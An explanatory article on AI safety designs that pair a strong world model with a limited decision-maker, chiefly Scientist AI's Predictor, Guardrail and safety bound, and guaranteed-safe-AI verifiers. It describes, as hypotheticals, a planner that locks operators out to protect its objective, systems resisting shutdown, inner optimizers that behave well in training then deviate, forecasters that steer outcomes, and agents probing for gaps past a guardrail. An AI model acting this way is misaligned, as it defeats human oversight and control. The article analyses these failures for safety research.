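# AI designs that join a strong world model to a limited decision-maker

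## What these designs have in common and what they assume

An AI system that acts in the world predicts what will happen and chooses what to do. Some proposals for safe advanced AI give these jobs to separate parts of the system, so that designers can train the predicting part as much as possible while keeping the choosing part weak, subject to a check, or absent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. Other designs check an AI's plans against a verified model of its surroundings, or have a limited planner search a model learned by a neural network. All of these designs assume that prediction and choice stay separate once the system is built and running, but that assumption can fail in several ways.

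### Prediction and choice at a reservoir

In a town where two pumps fill a reservoir from a river, a computer might record the water level, rainfall and pump settings every hour. Engineers can use these records to train a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a given action. This model takes the past week's records and a pump setting and forecasts the water level, such as 39.2 metres by noon tomorrow, give or take 10 centimetres. The decision policy is the part that selects what the system does or outputs. Here it chooses a pump setting based on the records and the town's target, say a level between 38 and 40 metres.

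Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes both parts as conditional probabilities. The world model, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of the next observation, given the history so far and the current action. The policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), gives the probability of an action, given the same history and a task g. The task usually appears only in the policy. For example, running both pumps overnight has the same effect on the reservoir's water level whether the town wants it full or empty. This is the plainest reason to think the two parts can be separated.

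The model must take the action as an input. Suppose a network learned only from video of the reservoir, with no record of the pumps. It would learn that low water tends to rise, because operators switch the pumps on when the water is low. Its forecasts would be decent but useless for deciding whether to switch the pumps on.

A decision policy can be a fixed rule, such as turning the pumps on when the water level is below 38 metres, or a network that imitates past operators. It can also be a planner, which searches for actions whose predicted results score well in a world model. The reservoir's planner might generate 1,000 pump schedules for the coming week, run each through the world model and keep the one whose forecast stays closest to the target. It then applies only the first hour of that schedule, reads the gauge and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

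The separation principle in classical control theory describes a case in which splitting estimation from control doesn't reduce performance. When a system's dynamics are linear, its noise is Gaussian and its costs are quadratic, engineers can design the best estimator of the system's state separately from the best controller for a state known exactly, and the combination is optimal. The principle takes the equations of motion as given, so its guarantee doesn't cover errors in a learned model. "Optimal" also means lowest expected cost, which is safe only if the cost function covers everything that matters. Some recent robotics research combines the parts instead. The "world-action models" that Zhu describes learn actions and their consequences jointly, often with shared internal representations, which leaves no obvious boundary between the world model and the decision-maker.

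### Why limit one part and not the other

People want knowledge from advanced AI, such as whether a drug will work or whether a policy will cut emissions. But most of what safety researchers fear comes from systems that strongly pursue goals. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out the argument in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and credit it to the researcher Steve Omohundro. Plans that keep a system from being shut down or redirected, or that gain it more energy and computing power, score well under almost any objective, even a harmless-sounding one, because they make the objective easier to achieve.

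Suppose the reservoir's planner has access to the water company's whole computer network, and its objective is to maximize the probability that the level stays between 38 and 40 metres. Because an operator might one day override the pumps by mistake, a plan that locks the operators out scores slightly higher than the same plan without the lockout, and a search thorough enough to find it will select it. The world model has made no error, since it correctly predicted that the lockout would work.

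Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, and argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of lost control. LawZero, the organization developing the design, therefore plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, 2026). The decomposition is useful, but it doesn't show that any real training process can produce intelligence without the other two.

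Safety is also a reason to make the predictor strong. Bengio and colleagues require an AI that checks another's actions to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a weaker checker would be easier to get around. They also expect more computing power to bring a pure predictor's answers closer to the correct probabilities, but to make an agent with the wrong goals more dangerous. They acknowledge that a predictor's knowledge can still be harmful, since a person could ask it how to build a weapon.

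The idea of limiting the decision-maker is older than these designs. Alignment theorists call one version mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal with deliberately limited effort or extremity instead of seeking the best-scoring action. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops once it has painted the car, while a maximizer keeps going because it can always make it slightly more certain that at least one car is pink. Capping the goal does not help. Taylor and colleagues show that a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips could spend every available resource on making sure the count is right. Accepting any plan above a threshold, such as a 95% chance of success, is not enough either, because the most extreme plans also meet it. Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems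 of 2016 were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder. They listed deliberate mildness as an open problem, partly because nobody knew how to measure how hard a system is optimizing.

### Four ways to limit choice

The strictest limit is to let the system only answer questions. The reservoir's operators ask how likely the water is to pass 40 metres by Friday if both pumps run overnight. They get a probability and set the pumps themselves. Scientist AI works this way in its basic form. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build it around a component that only assigns probabilities to statements. Even this system affects the world, because people act on its answers.

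In a looser arrangement, the system proposes actions and a check can veto them. For example, a planner of any strength suggests a pump schedule, and the check blocks it if the chance of sending water over the dam exceeds, say, one in 100,000. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the check on a mathematical guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system stays within a formal statement of acceptable outcomes. Scientist AI can also act as the check on other AI systems, using a probability estimate. Any veto needs a safe default action, and leaving the pumps as they are, which is fine on a dry day, would be a bad default in a flood.

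The third option limits the search. The reservoir's planner might look only one day ahead, or compare a dozen schedules instead of every possible one. Makers of chess programs have long capped search depth to give human players a chance. Modular planners for robots also search within a budget. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested a standard planner that samples 300 sequences of 25 actions in each of 30 rounds. That budget is more an engineering setting than a safety measure, but it still limits the planner's choices.

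Finally, the system can sample from ordinary actions. Engineers take ten years of the operators' own pump settings, rank them by predicted result and let the system draw one at random from the best 1%. The system will almost never pick a setting that no operator would use, however well it scores. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, use this rule. It is hard to find a pool of actions in which a random draw is safe and the top 1% is still good enough for the task.

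Brief search and sampling are both attempts at mild optimization. Question-answering and vetoes instead restrict what the system can output, and the system may still do a great deal of optimization internally.

### Four conditions for the split

Whichever limit the designers choose, the split has to deliver four things, and a design can deliver most of them and still be unsafe.

These designs assume that learning to predict does not create goals. Training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, but does not determine how the network produces them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised the possibility that a trained network is itself an optimizer, with an objective that differs from the one it was trained on. A simpler risk is that selecting forecasters for accuracy can favour those that influence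 what they predict. Suppose the reservoir's forecasts are public. A forecast of severe shortage leads farmers to fill their tanks before rationing starts, which lowers the water level. If engineers keep whichever version of the forecaster has the smallest errors after publication, they may favour versions that announce shortages, and the forecaster will then influence the water level even though it was not designed to. Bengio and colleagues (2026) forbid this kind of selection. Proof can establish what a training procedure rewards, so it can address this problem. Goals that arise by accident inside a large network are harder to rule out by proof, so researchers also need behavioural tests and direct inspection of trained networks.

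The limit on choice must apply to the whole system. A short script can turn an answer-only forecaster into an agent by asking it every hour what an expert operator would do to sell the most water, then applying the answer to the pumps. Bengio and colleagues described this conversion in 2025 and noted that a user could do it by accident. Mildness can fail in a similar way. *Mild optimization* points out that a system that accepts any good-enough plan may also accept a plan to build a maximizer. For example, a reservoir planner with permission to install software could meet its modest target with very little effort by installing an aggressive scheduling program and giving it control of the pumps. Proofs help when they cover the complete system, but they usually cover only a component. The safety argument in the 2026 paper, for instance, covers a single predictor but not the agents that other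 people build on top of it. Experiments on assembled systems can fill part of that gap.

These designs assume that the planner's way of choosing doesn't favour options the world model misjudges. Suppose each of 1,000 pump schedules would really leave the water 20 centimetres from its target, and the forecasts err at random by up to 15 centimetres either way. The most favourable forecast will show a miss of about 5 centimetres, so the planner will select that schedule, and the water will end up 20 centimetres off. With only ten schedules, the most favourable forecast would typically show about 8 centimetres, which is less wrong. Comparing more schedules therefore makes the chosen forecast less accurate, although the model itself hasn't changed. When the schedules differ in real quality, the planner can pass over a sound one for one that the model badly misjudges, such as a rapid switching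 pattern that appears nowhere in the records and would burn out a pump. A veto that relies on the same faulty forecasts will approve that schedule too.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a failure of this condition as a ranking error, in which the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that such errors are close to unavoidable when the set of available policies is large. Tian and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated task of steering through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted results kept improving.

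The last condition is that the system must be useful enough that nobody loosens the limit. If an operator has to read the reservoir adviser's answers at night, the company will be tempted to let the adviser control the pumps directly, and a competitor may already have done so. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that commercial and military rivalry favours more autonomous AI systems. Theorems about a predictor can't settle whether a restrained design survives that pressure. Experiments can measure how much a limit reduces performance, and the history of projects that tried to build such systems shows whether their builders kept to the limit. Limiting the system can also conflict with keeping it useful. In the door-steering task, stopping the search at the best point avoided much of the damage from the model's errors, but the planner still failed 44% of the time, and an operator who needs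 the task done will look for a stronger system.

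## The mathematical argument that a predictor can be trained without goals

Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the Scientist AI design in 2025, have tried to prove the first of the four conditions, that learning to predict creates no goals. Their design paired a world model that generates causal theories with an "inference machine" that answers questions by weighing those theories. Their original safety argument was mostly about a perfectly trained system. Given the data, each question has one correct probability, so such a system cannot choose its answers to influence the world. But real networks are not perfectly trained, and their small errors could all favor the same outcome.

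In 2026 Bengio and colleagues addressed this gap with an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor (their name for the component that assigns probabilities to statements). LawZero announced the result as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In the paper, Bengio and colleagues call it "semi-formal", which is more accurate because the bound is a theorem but the reasons for thinking that it is small are informal.

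### How the Predictor learns from text

Language models learn by predicting the next word in human text, so they learn what people would write, including when they lie or want something. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Yoshua Bengio argued that models inherit human drives this way, and gave the example of AIs that disobey instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown.

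Scientist AI would use much the same text but rewrite it first, a step LawZero calls contextualization. If a farmers' newsletter prints "The dam is leaking," the training record becomes "The farmers' newsletter wrote on 3 May that the dam is leaking," which is true even if the dam is not leaking. Such records are called communication acts. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts, so the reservoir's gauge readings would qualify but a scientific paper's conclusions would not. The researchers have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not yet published a finished algorithm.

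Whether the dam leaks is then a latent variable, meaning something unrecorded that the system must infer. Each time the system learns from a claim, it has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. A competing explanation might be that the newsletter's writers wanted money for repairs.

Suppose 2% of dams like this one leak, and the newsletter would print the sentence with probability 60% if the dam leaked and 5% if it didn't. If the sentence is printed, Bayes' rule gives a leak probability of 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.049), or about 20%. A hundred websites that copy the newsletter hardly change this, because they would copy the sentence whether or not the dam leaked. A seepage reading that is ten times as likely if the dam leaks raises the probability to about 71%. An operator who asks about the leak in the factual form gets that probability, while a language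 model would produce what some person might say about the dam.

For the whole dataset, the calculation starts from a prior P₀, a spread of probability over possible causal models of the world that favours shorter models. Conditioning on the n training records, Dₙ, gives the posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Pₙ is the probability that statement y is true, given the context x and all the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for anything as large as the world, so a neural network, the Predictor Q, learns to approximate it. The training loss J must be zero when Q matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. The network starts from random weights. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this helps safety because pursuing a persistent goal takes many coordinated choices, which a random network is very unlikely to make.

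A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant to a question, such as "seepage rose after the March rain". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements to produce an answer. This is slower than querying the network directly, but it can be more accurate, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes propose misleading arguments. They compare it to an untrusted prover and the Predictor to a reliable verifier that checks the prover's work, so the safety argument depends entirely on the Predictor.

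### What the system releases

Ordinary code called the Scaffold surrounds the Predictor and controls which queries it gets and which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a Guardrail. The designers describe a harm H in words, and the Scaffold gets the Predictor's probability of H if the system gives the answer and if it stays silent. If giving the answer would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the system outputs "no prediction" instead. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so adding 0.7 to it roughly doubles the odds.

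Let α = 0.7 and H be serious damage to the dam. An operator asks for a pumping schedule, and the Predictor estimates the chance of damage at 1 in 10,000 if the system stays silent and 3 in 10,000 if it answers. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, which is more than α, so the Scaffold withholds the schedule. If the dam were already in trouble and answering would raise the chance of damage from 20% to 30%, the log-odds would rise by only 0.54, and the Scaffold would release the schedule. A rule based on odds suits rare catastrophes, but where the background risk is high, designers would need a smaller α or some other limit. Bengio and colleagues also assume that silence is a safe default.

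Many small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.1, and the increases add, the odds grow about 22,000-fold and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes 69%. The design therefore has a second threshold, A_safe, for the total increase over a deployment. Keeping the increase from each answer below α does not guarantee that the total stays below A_safe. The researchers assume that the total stays below A_safe for the exact posterior, and say that anyone deploying the system would have to check this assumption.

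### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never favours a Predictor for what its outputs would cause in the world. The loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior. This rules out reinforcement learning from the results of deployed answers, keeping whichever reservoir forecaster had the smallest errors after its forecasts were published, and rewarding a Predictor for consequences it merely expects to have.

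The rule restricts only what training rewards, so the Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, since a Guardrail that couldn't do so would be useless. Engineers may also record what happened after a release and add it to a later Predictor's dataset, as they would any other evidence.

Bengio and colleagues consider relabellings of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every probability under the prior, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. For a Predictor Q and such a relabelling σ, σQ is the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer its relabelled version. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every σ, so an objective that rewarded heads more than tails would not qualify. Each training update must also treat Q and σQ alike. The exact posterior has the same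 symmetry because it depends only on the prior and the data, and σ changes neither.

The paper's example is a random walk, in which a marker on a number line moves one place right or left at each step. The chance of a move to the right equals the probability the Predictor has announced, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Any announcement in this range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy does not prevent the Predictor from steering the marker. For instance, it could bring the marker to +5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

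The relabelling that swaps left and right exposes this. A consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z)

so if it announces 75% at −3, it must announce 25% at +3. The Predictor that steers to +5 announces 75% at both and fails the test.

A Predictor that steers the marker to zero satisfies the mirror rule. It announces 25% when the marker is on the positive side and 75% when it is on the negative side, which keeps the marker close to zero. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception. A Predictor could also hold the marker five places from zero on whichever side the marker starts, because that behavior is also its own mirror image.

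The symmetry therefore protects only against preferences between futures that have equally probable twins. It is hard to name such a twin for a future in which operators lose control of the pumps. The researchers say that the strength of the protection depends on how many twins exist and can be described in the system's language, but they do not analyse this. They also apply the symmetry requirement to the training process rather than to each Predictor, because a half-trained network with lopsided errors would fail it. The symmetry therefore supports the claim that training does not select for Predictors that steer, but it does not by itself rule them out.

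### The bound

A Predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind its Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. The argument concerns harms that take many coordinated errors, such as escaping human oversight or concentrating resources in one actor's hands. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses the game of Go to illustrate how rare such coordination is. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. In a similar example from the 2026 paper, a Guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If each error has a 1% chance and errors are independent, the probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

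These figures alone are weak evidence about trained networks. Random play almost never wins at Go, but trained programs beat the best human players. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is supposed to find one. The important question is whether training also finds dangerous ones.

The theorem deals with this by comparing Predictors that are equally accurate. It sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, when networks are drawn at random as they are before training. C_bad is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

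P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. As the researchers say, the theorem is algebra if we assume that a finite C_bad exists. It is informative only if this product is small.

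### A worked case

Bengio and colleagues give a formula for an idealized case. Picture the difference between a Predictor's answers and the exact posterior as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question. All Predictors in a band have arrows of the same length, and the arrows point in every direction equally often. Suppose m of the dimensions matter for the harm. A Predictor's harm score is the share of its arrow's squared length that lies in those dimensions, and the average score is u = m/d. The fraction of Predictors that reach a higher score v is at most

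exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, the average score is 0.01. Suppose a Predictor becomes dangerous at a score of 0.05. Then D is about 0.0413 and the exponent is about −20.6, so at most about 1 in a billion random Predictors in the band are dangerous.

Training can multiply this fraction:

| Enrichment by training | Bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
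|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 1 billion |
| e¹⁰ (about 22,000 times) | about 1 in 42,000 |
| e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million times) | about 0.35% |
| e²¹ (about 1.3 billion times) | above 100%, so it rules out nothing |

The researchers expect the exponent in the left-hand column to be on the order of m, which is 10 here, but this estimate doesn't specify the constant multiplying m. A constant of 1.5 gives the 0.35% row, and a constant of 2.1 gives the row where the bound is useless.

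The paper argues that a real Predictor answers an astronomically large number of questions, far more than 1,000, while a harm depends on relatively few, so the exponent should far outweigh anything that training adds. The extra questions help a great deal if danger always requires 5% of the total error, but they may not help at all if it requires errors of a fixed size. If the typical error per question stays the same as questions are added, and the harm needs the same ten answers to be wrong by the same amount, those answers make up an ever smaller share of the total error. With a million questions, danger begins at a score of 0.00005, still five times the average, and the bound is about 1.6 in a billion, slightly worse than with 1,000.

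Accuracy helps more in that version because a harmful error becomes a larger multiple of the typical error as the typical error shrinks. If danger began at ten times the average score instead of five, the bound would fall below 1 in 10³⁰. This fits the researchers' view that accuracy and safety support each other in their design. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely to point in any direction. If greater error on harm-related questions raised the average score from 0.01 to 0.03, the bound with 1,000 dimensions would be about 6%, before any increase from training.

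### Why the factors might be small

The argument that C_bad is small starts from consequence-invariant training. No part of the training signal is based on whether a Predictor is dangerous, so training could concentrate on dangerous ones only by accident. That would require some feature that affects training, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss, to be correlated with danger among equally accurate networks.

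This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof. Gradient descent favors some networks over others with the same loss, and researchers only partly understand this bias. A network might predict people well by learning one general planning routine and reusing it everywhere. If gradient descent finds such networks more easily than others that are equally accurate, and if they are more likely to misuse the routine, C_bad could be large even though nobody rewarded planning. Bengio and colleagues propose taking networks with matched losses and testing whether gradients or curvature predict membership in some stand-in for the dangerous group. A strong prediction would count against the argument.

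The other factor, R_shell, is hard to measure for a different reason. It is a fraction of the networks that have low loss at random initialization, and in practice we have no such networks to examine. Drawing random weights until one network happened to predict the world well would take longer than the universe has existed. R_shell is still well defined mathematically, but the argument requires these hypothetical networks to resemble the ones that training produces. Any difference between them is included in C_bad, where it is just as hard to detect.

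Experiments could still refute a proposed value. The researchers suggest training many Predictors from independent starting points and attacking them to find dangerous ones within a narrow loss band. Finding many would show that the assumed fraction was too small, but it could still be too small even if the attacks found none.

The paper also gives a simpler result that needs no assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior behind its Guardrail. But this result doesn't guarantee safety at any finite stage of training, and every real system will be at a finite stage.

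### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers a single Predictor whose errors together favour a particular harm. It does not cover mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, even if a wrong forecast leads operators to flood the valley and many people die. It also does not cover misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact.

The argument also does not cover the first products that may carry the Scientist AI name. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to begin with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Such a model has already learned to imitate people and has usually gone through reinforcement learning, so the estimate of how rare dangerous networks are at random initialization does not apply to it.

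### An optimizer inside the Predictor

The oldest worry about this kind of design is that training a network to predict may produce one that pursues a goal internally, as Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019. One argument for expecting this is that predicting a complicated world well requires deciding what to compute next, which evidence to use and when to stop, and training shapes those decisions to serve accuracy. A network that makes these decisions well might keep pursuing accuracy, or some related aim, in new ways once it can influence its own inputs. During training it would behave like any honest Predictor, because honest answers score best.

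A good reply is that gradient descent doesn't produce a finished schemer in one step. An early, clumsy version would sometimes misjudge its situation and distort an answer during training, and gradient descent would then adjust the weights to make that behaviour less likely. Many other hidden behaviours, such as crashing on the first day of deployment, are compatible with perfect training scores, and nobody expects those by default. This reply shifts the burden of proof, but it does not rule out a network that learns to plan because it improves prediction and later misapplies that skill.

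Bengio and colleagues answer that, whatever the source of the errors, causing H requires a coordinated pattern of them on questions that matter to the Guardrail, and such patterns are rare within each loss band. This argument doesn't try to exclude inner optimizers. The design also gives the Predictor no memory between questions, so a plan that spans many answers can't rely on stored notes. The training questions must include a minimum share of the harm questions that the Guardrail will ask, so that errors on them count toward the loss.

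These measures make an inner optimizer harder to sustain. But the chatbot figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes 10,000 separate errors, and an inner optimizer would produce all of them from one cause. The relevant probability is then that of the cause, which could be far higher. The researchers correctly say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument then depends on the actual values of R_shell and C_bad, which can't be inferred from figures like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

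Loss is also measured on a finite sample of questions. A network could match the posterior on all of them but deviate on questions that look like deployment, for example because they mention later dates. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this kind of generalization among the ways predictors could come to influence outcomes without being trained on outcomes. It also lists selection by economic competition. Under consequence-invariant training, a developer may not select versions by their effects, but customers can still prefer one company's predictor to another's.

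### Information that never reaches the answers

A network's internal state may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". If a Predictor's weights encode that a schedule will crack the dam but its answer gives a low probability of damage, the answer provides no protection, even if it looks honest.

The proposed remedy is to express the hidden variables in the same natural language as the observed records, so an operator can ask about a fact that nobody recorded. The researchers expect the wording to keep its ordinary meaning because one fact has to explain many records at once. For example, the statement "compound C has property P" must fit measurements, translations, paraphrases and rival claims from many sources, and a private meaning would fit them badly. The Explainer also reasons through statements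 that the Predictor must rate consistently, so an argument that doesn't support its conclusion tends to raise the loss.

They prove a weaker kind of honesty on top of this. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions that users ask, confident answers that the posterior wouldn't support become vanishingly rare. Bengio summed up the result by saying that the system may fail to report something it could have deduced, but people can trust it when it is confident. The result extends to uncertain events if the question is about their probability. "The dam will crack" may have no definite answer yet, but "the posterior probability of a crack is below 1%" is either true or false. A Guardrail can then block an action whenever the Predictor isn't confident that the risk is low.

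"Vanishingly rare" applies to typical questions. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on some unusual questions, and an agent searching for a way past the Guardrail would have reason to find them. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the chance that the meaning of the latent variables drifts. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the problem of latent knowledge isn't fully solved. An optimizer in the weights could still give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety, and the paper again relies on the bound to protect against this.

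### Hazards missing from the data

Suppose again that rapid switching would burn out a pump, and that nothing in the dataset suggests it. The posterior gives a low probability of damage, the Predictor matches it exactly, and the Guardrail approves the switching. This Predictor is still safe by the paper's definition, because the definition measures danger with the posterior Pₙ rather than the true probabilities.

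This choice makes the theorem possible. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, so the safety question becomes how well training approximates a fixed target. Only more or better data can bring the posterior closer to the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior is adequate is a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

They do have reason to hope the Predictor will be cautious. A Bayesian system keeps every explanation that fits the data, including those in which the pump fails, and averages over them. If the dataset describes wear in other motors, some of those explanations should carry weight. This works when, as the paper requires, the prior includes a correct model of the world and the same causal laws hold in the past and the future. It also depends on nobody having rigged the prior or the dataset. If someone chose the training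 records so that the inference they best supported led to harm, the Predictor would still make that inference.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the chance that it comes true. Suppose investors are watching a forecast of whether a new dam will go ahead. If the system announces 50%, half the investors stay away and the chance is 50%. If it announces 95%, more of them invest and the chance is 95%. Each forecast matches the chance that results from announcing it. When an event has probability p and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first announcement and 0.0475 for the second. A system rewarded for accuracy after the fact would therefore have an incentive to announce 95% and make the dam more likely to be built, even though its reward depends only on how well it predicts the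 outcome.

In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor never chooses between these announcements. It is trained to answer hypothetical questions of the form "If the system announced q, how likely would the dam be?" The announcement is treated as an intervention, written do(Q̃ = q), which means its value is set from outside, as an experimenter would set it. Each question has one correct answer under the posterior, which is 50% for q = 50% and 95% for q = 95%. Training scores the answers against the posterior and gives no signal about which announcement would be easier to get right. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is an open problem. Ordinary data rarely show what would have followed from a different forecast. The 2026 paper suggests adding small artificial cases in which the effect of an announcement is known.

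The Scaffold chooses which forecast to announce. It looks for a forecast that matches the outcome predicted if that forecast is announced, and here it finds two. Its rule for choosing between them must be explicit and open to audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that chooses the forecast that commits least about the future, which would favour 50%. Either rule affects whether the dam gets built, so the design still influences the outcome, but through code that people can read instead of through the network.

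Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong, because the forecast affects the outcome. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care and is therefore too high, while any forecast of 70% or less doesn't trigger it and is too low. A predictor trained to be as accurate as possible would forecast exactly 70%, and these patients would get no extra care.

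For such cases, the 2026 paper suggests that the Scaffold could release the forecast with the smallest gap between the announcement and its predicted effect. This rule also picks 70%, because the gap there is 20 percentage points and above 70% it is at least 50. The Guardrail might not block this forecast, because releasing no forecast would probably leave the patients without care too. Removing the Predictor's stake in the outcome doesn't help the patients if the surrounding code applies the wrong rule.

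It would be better to tell the doctors both conditional probabilities, 90% without care and 20% with it. Hudson shows that this can fail when the predictor is rewarded on outcomes. If it claims that care would raise the risk above 90%, the doctors withhold care, and its accurate forecast for untreated patients earns a better score than an honest answer would have. Hudson proposes having two or more predictors compete for a fixed total score, so that none of them gains by making the outcome easier to predict. In experiments in a toy environment, this training removed manipulative behaviour that the models had already learned. Scientist AI removes the same incentive by scoring answers against the posterior instead of the outcome. This works only as well as training can estimate the posterior, which nobody can observe directly.

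### What a proof can establish about goals

The 2026 paper proves that the exact posterior has no preference between equally probable futures. The researchers also argue that an objective that rewarded favoured outcomes would break the symmetry they require. Developers who follow the rules remove one known source of goals. This conclusion holds for networks of any size, which is more cases than any set of behavioural tests could cover.

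Deriving a small C_bad would require a theory of which equally accurate networks gradient descent tends to find, and Bengio and colleagues do not offer one. The first condition therefore still depends partly on evidence from trained networks. Under the theorem, the relevant evidence is how often dangerous Predictors turn up among equally accurate ones and whether training makes them more common.

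## Proposals to check an AI's plans against a verified model of the world

The bound that Bengio and colleagues derived covers a Predictor that only answers questions. Guaranteed safe AI, the family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, is for systems that act. The acting system may have goals, and it can be very capable and completely untrusted, because its plans take effect only after a separate check has shown that they are safe.

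### World model, specification and verifier

The check uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines unacceptable outcomes in the model's terms. The verifier is a program that establishes how reliably a plan avoids those outcomes according to the model. Its result may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time grows.

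Without a world model, engineers can prove facts about a program's outputs, such as that it never tells a valve to open twice in one second, but they can't prove that the valve's movements won't flood a street. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where it can't be exact, to overestimate what might happen. They would rather make the world model readable than the AI's policy because the model may be simpler, as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They call whether this holds in other domains an empirical question.

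They grade ways of building each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
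| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic with neural networks supplying some concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–2: ad hoc or standard tests | 3–5: randomized and automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would eventually cover every input | 8: known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

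Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A design can mix levels. It might combine a rigorous model of a car's sensors with a looser model of the pedestrians around it. But a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only what would happen in the simulator.

### The gatekeeper

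In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a research programme around this idea for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme centred on a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the equipment it would control.

In this design, AI models of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change, as programmers review each other's code. A separate AI, which may be far more capable than any person, produces a controller for the task and a proof certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program to check. The certificate must show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below an agreed limit under every condition the world model allows. If the program accepts the certificate, the controller goes into service.

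People don't need to trust the AI that searches for the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can verify.

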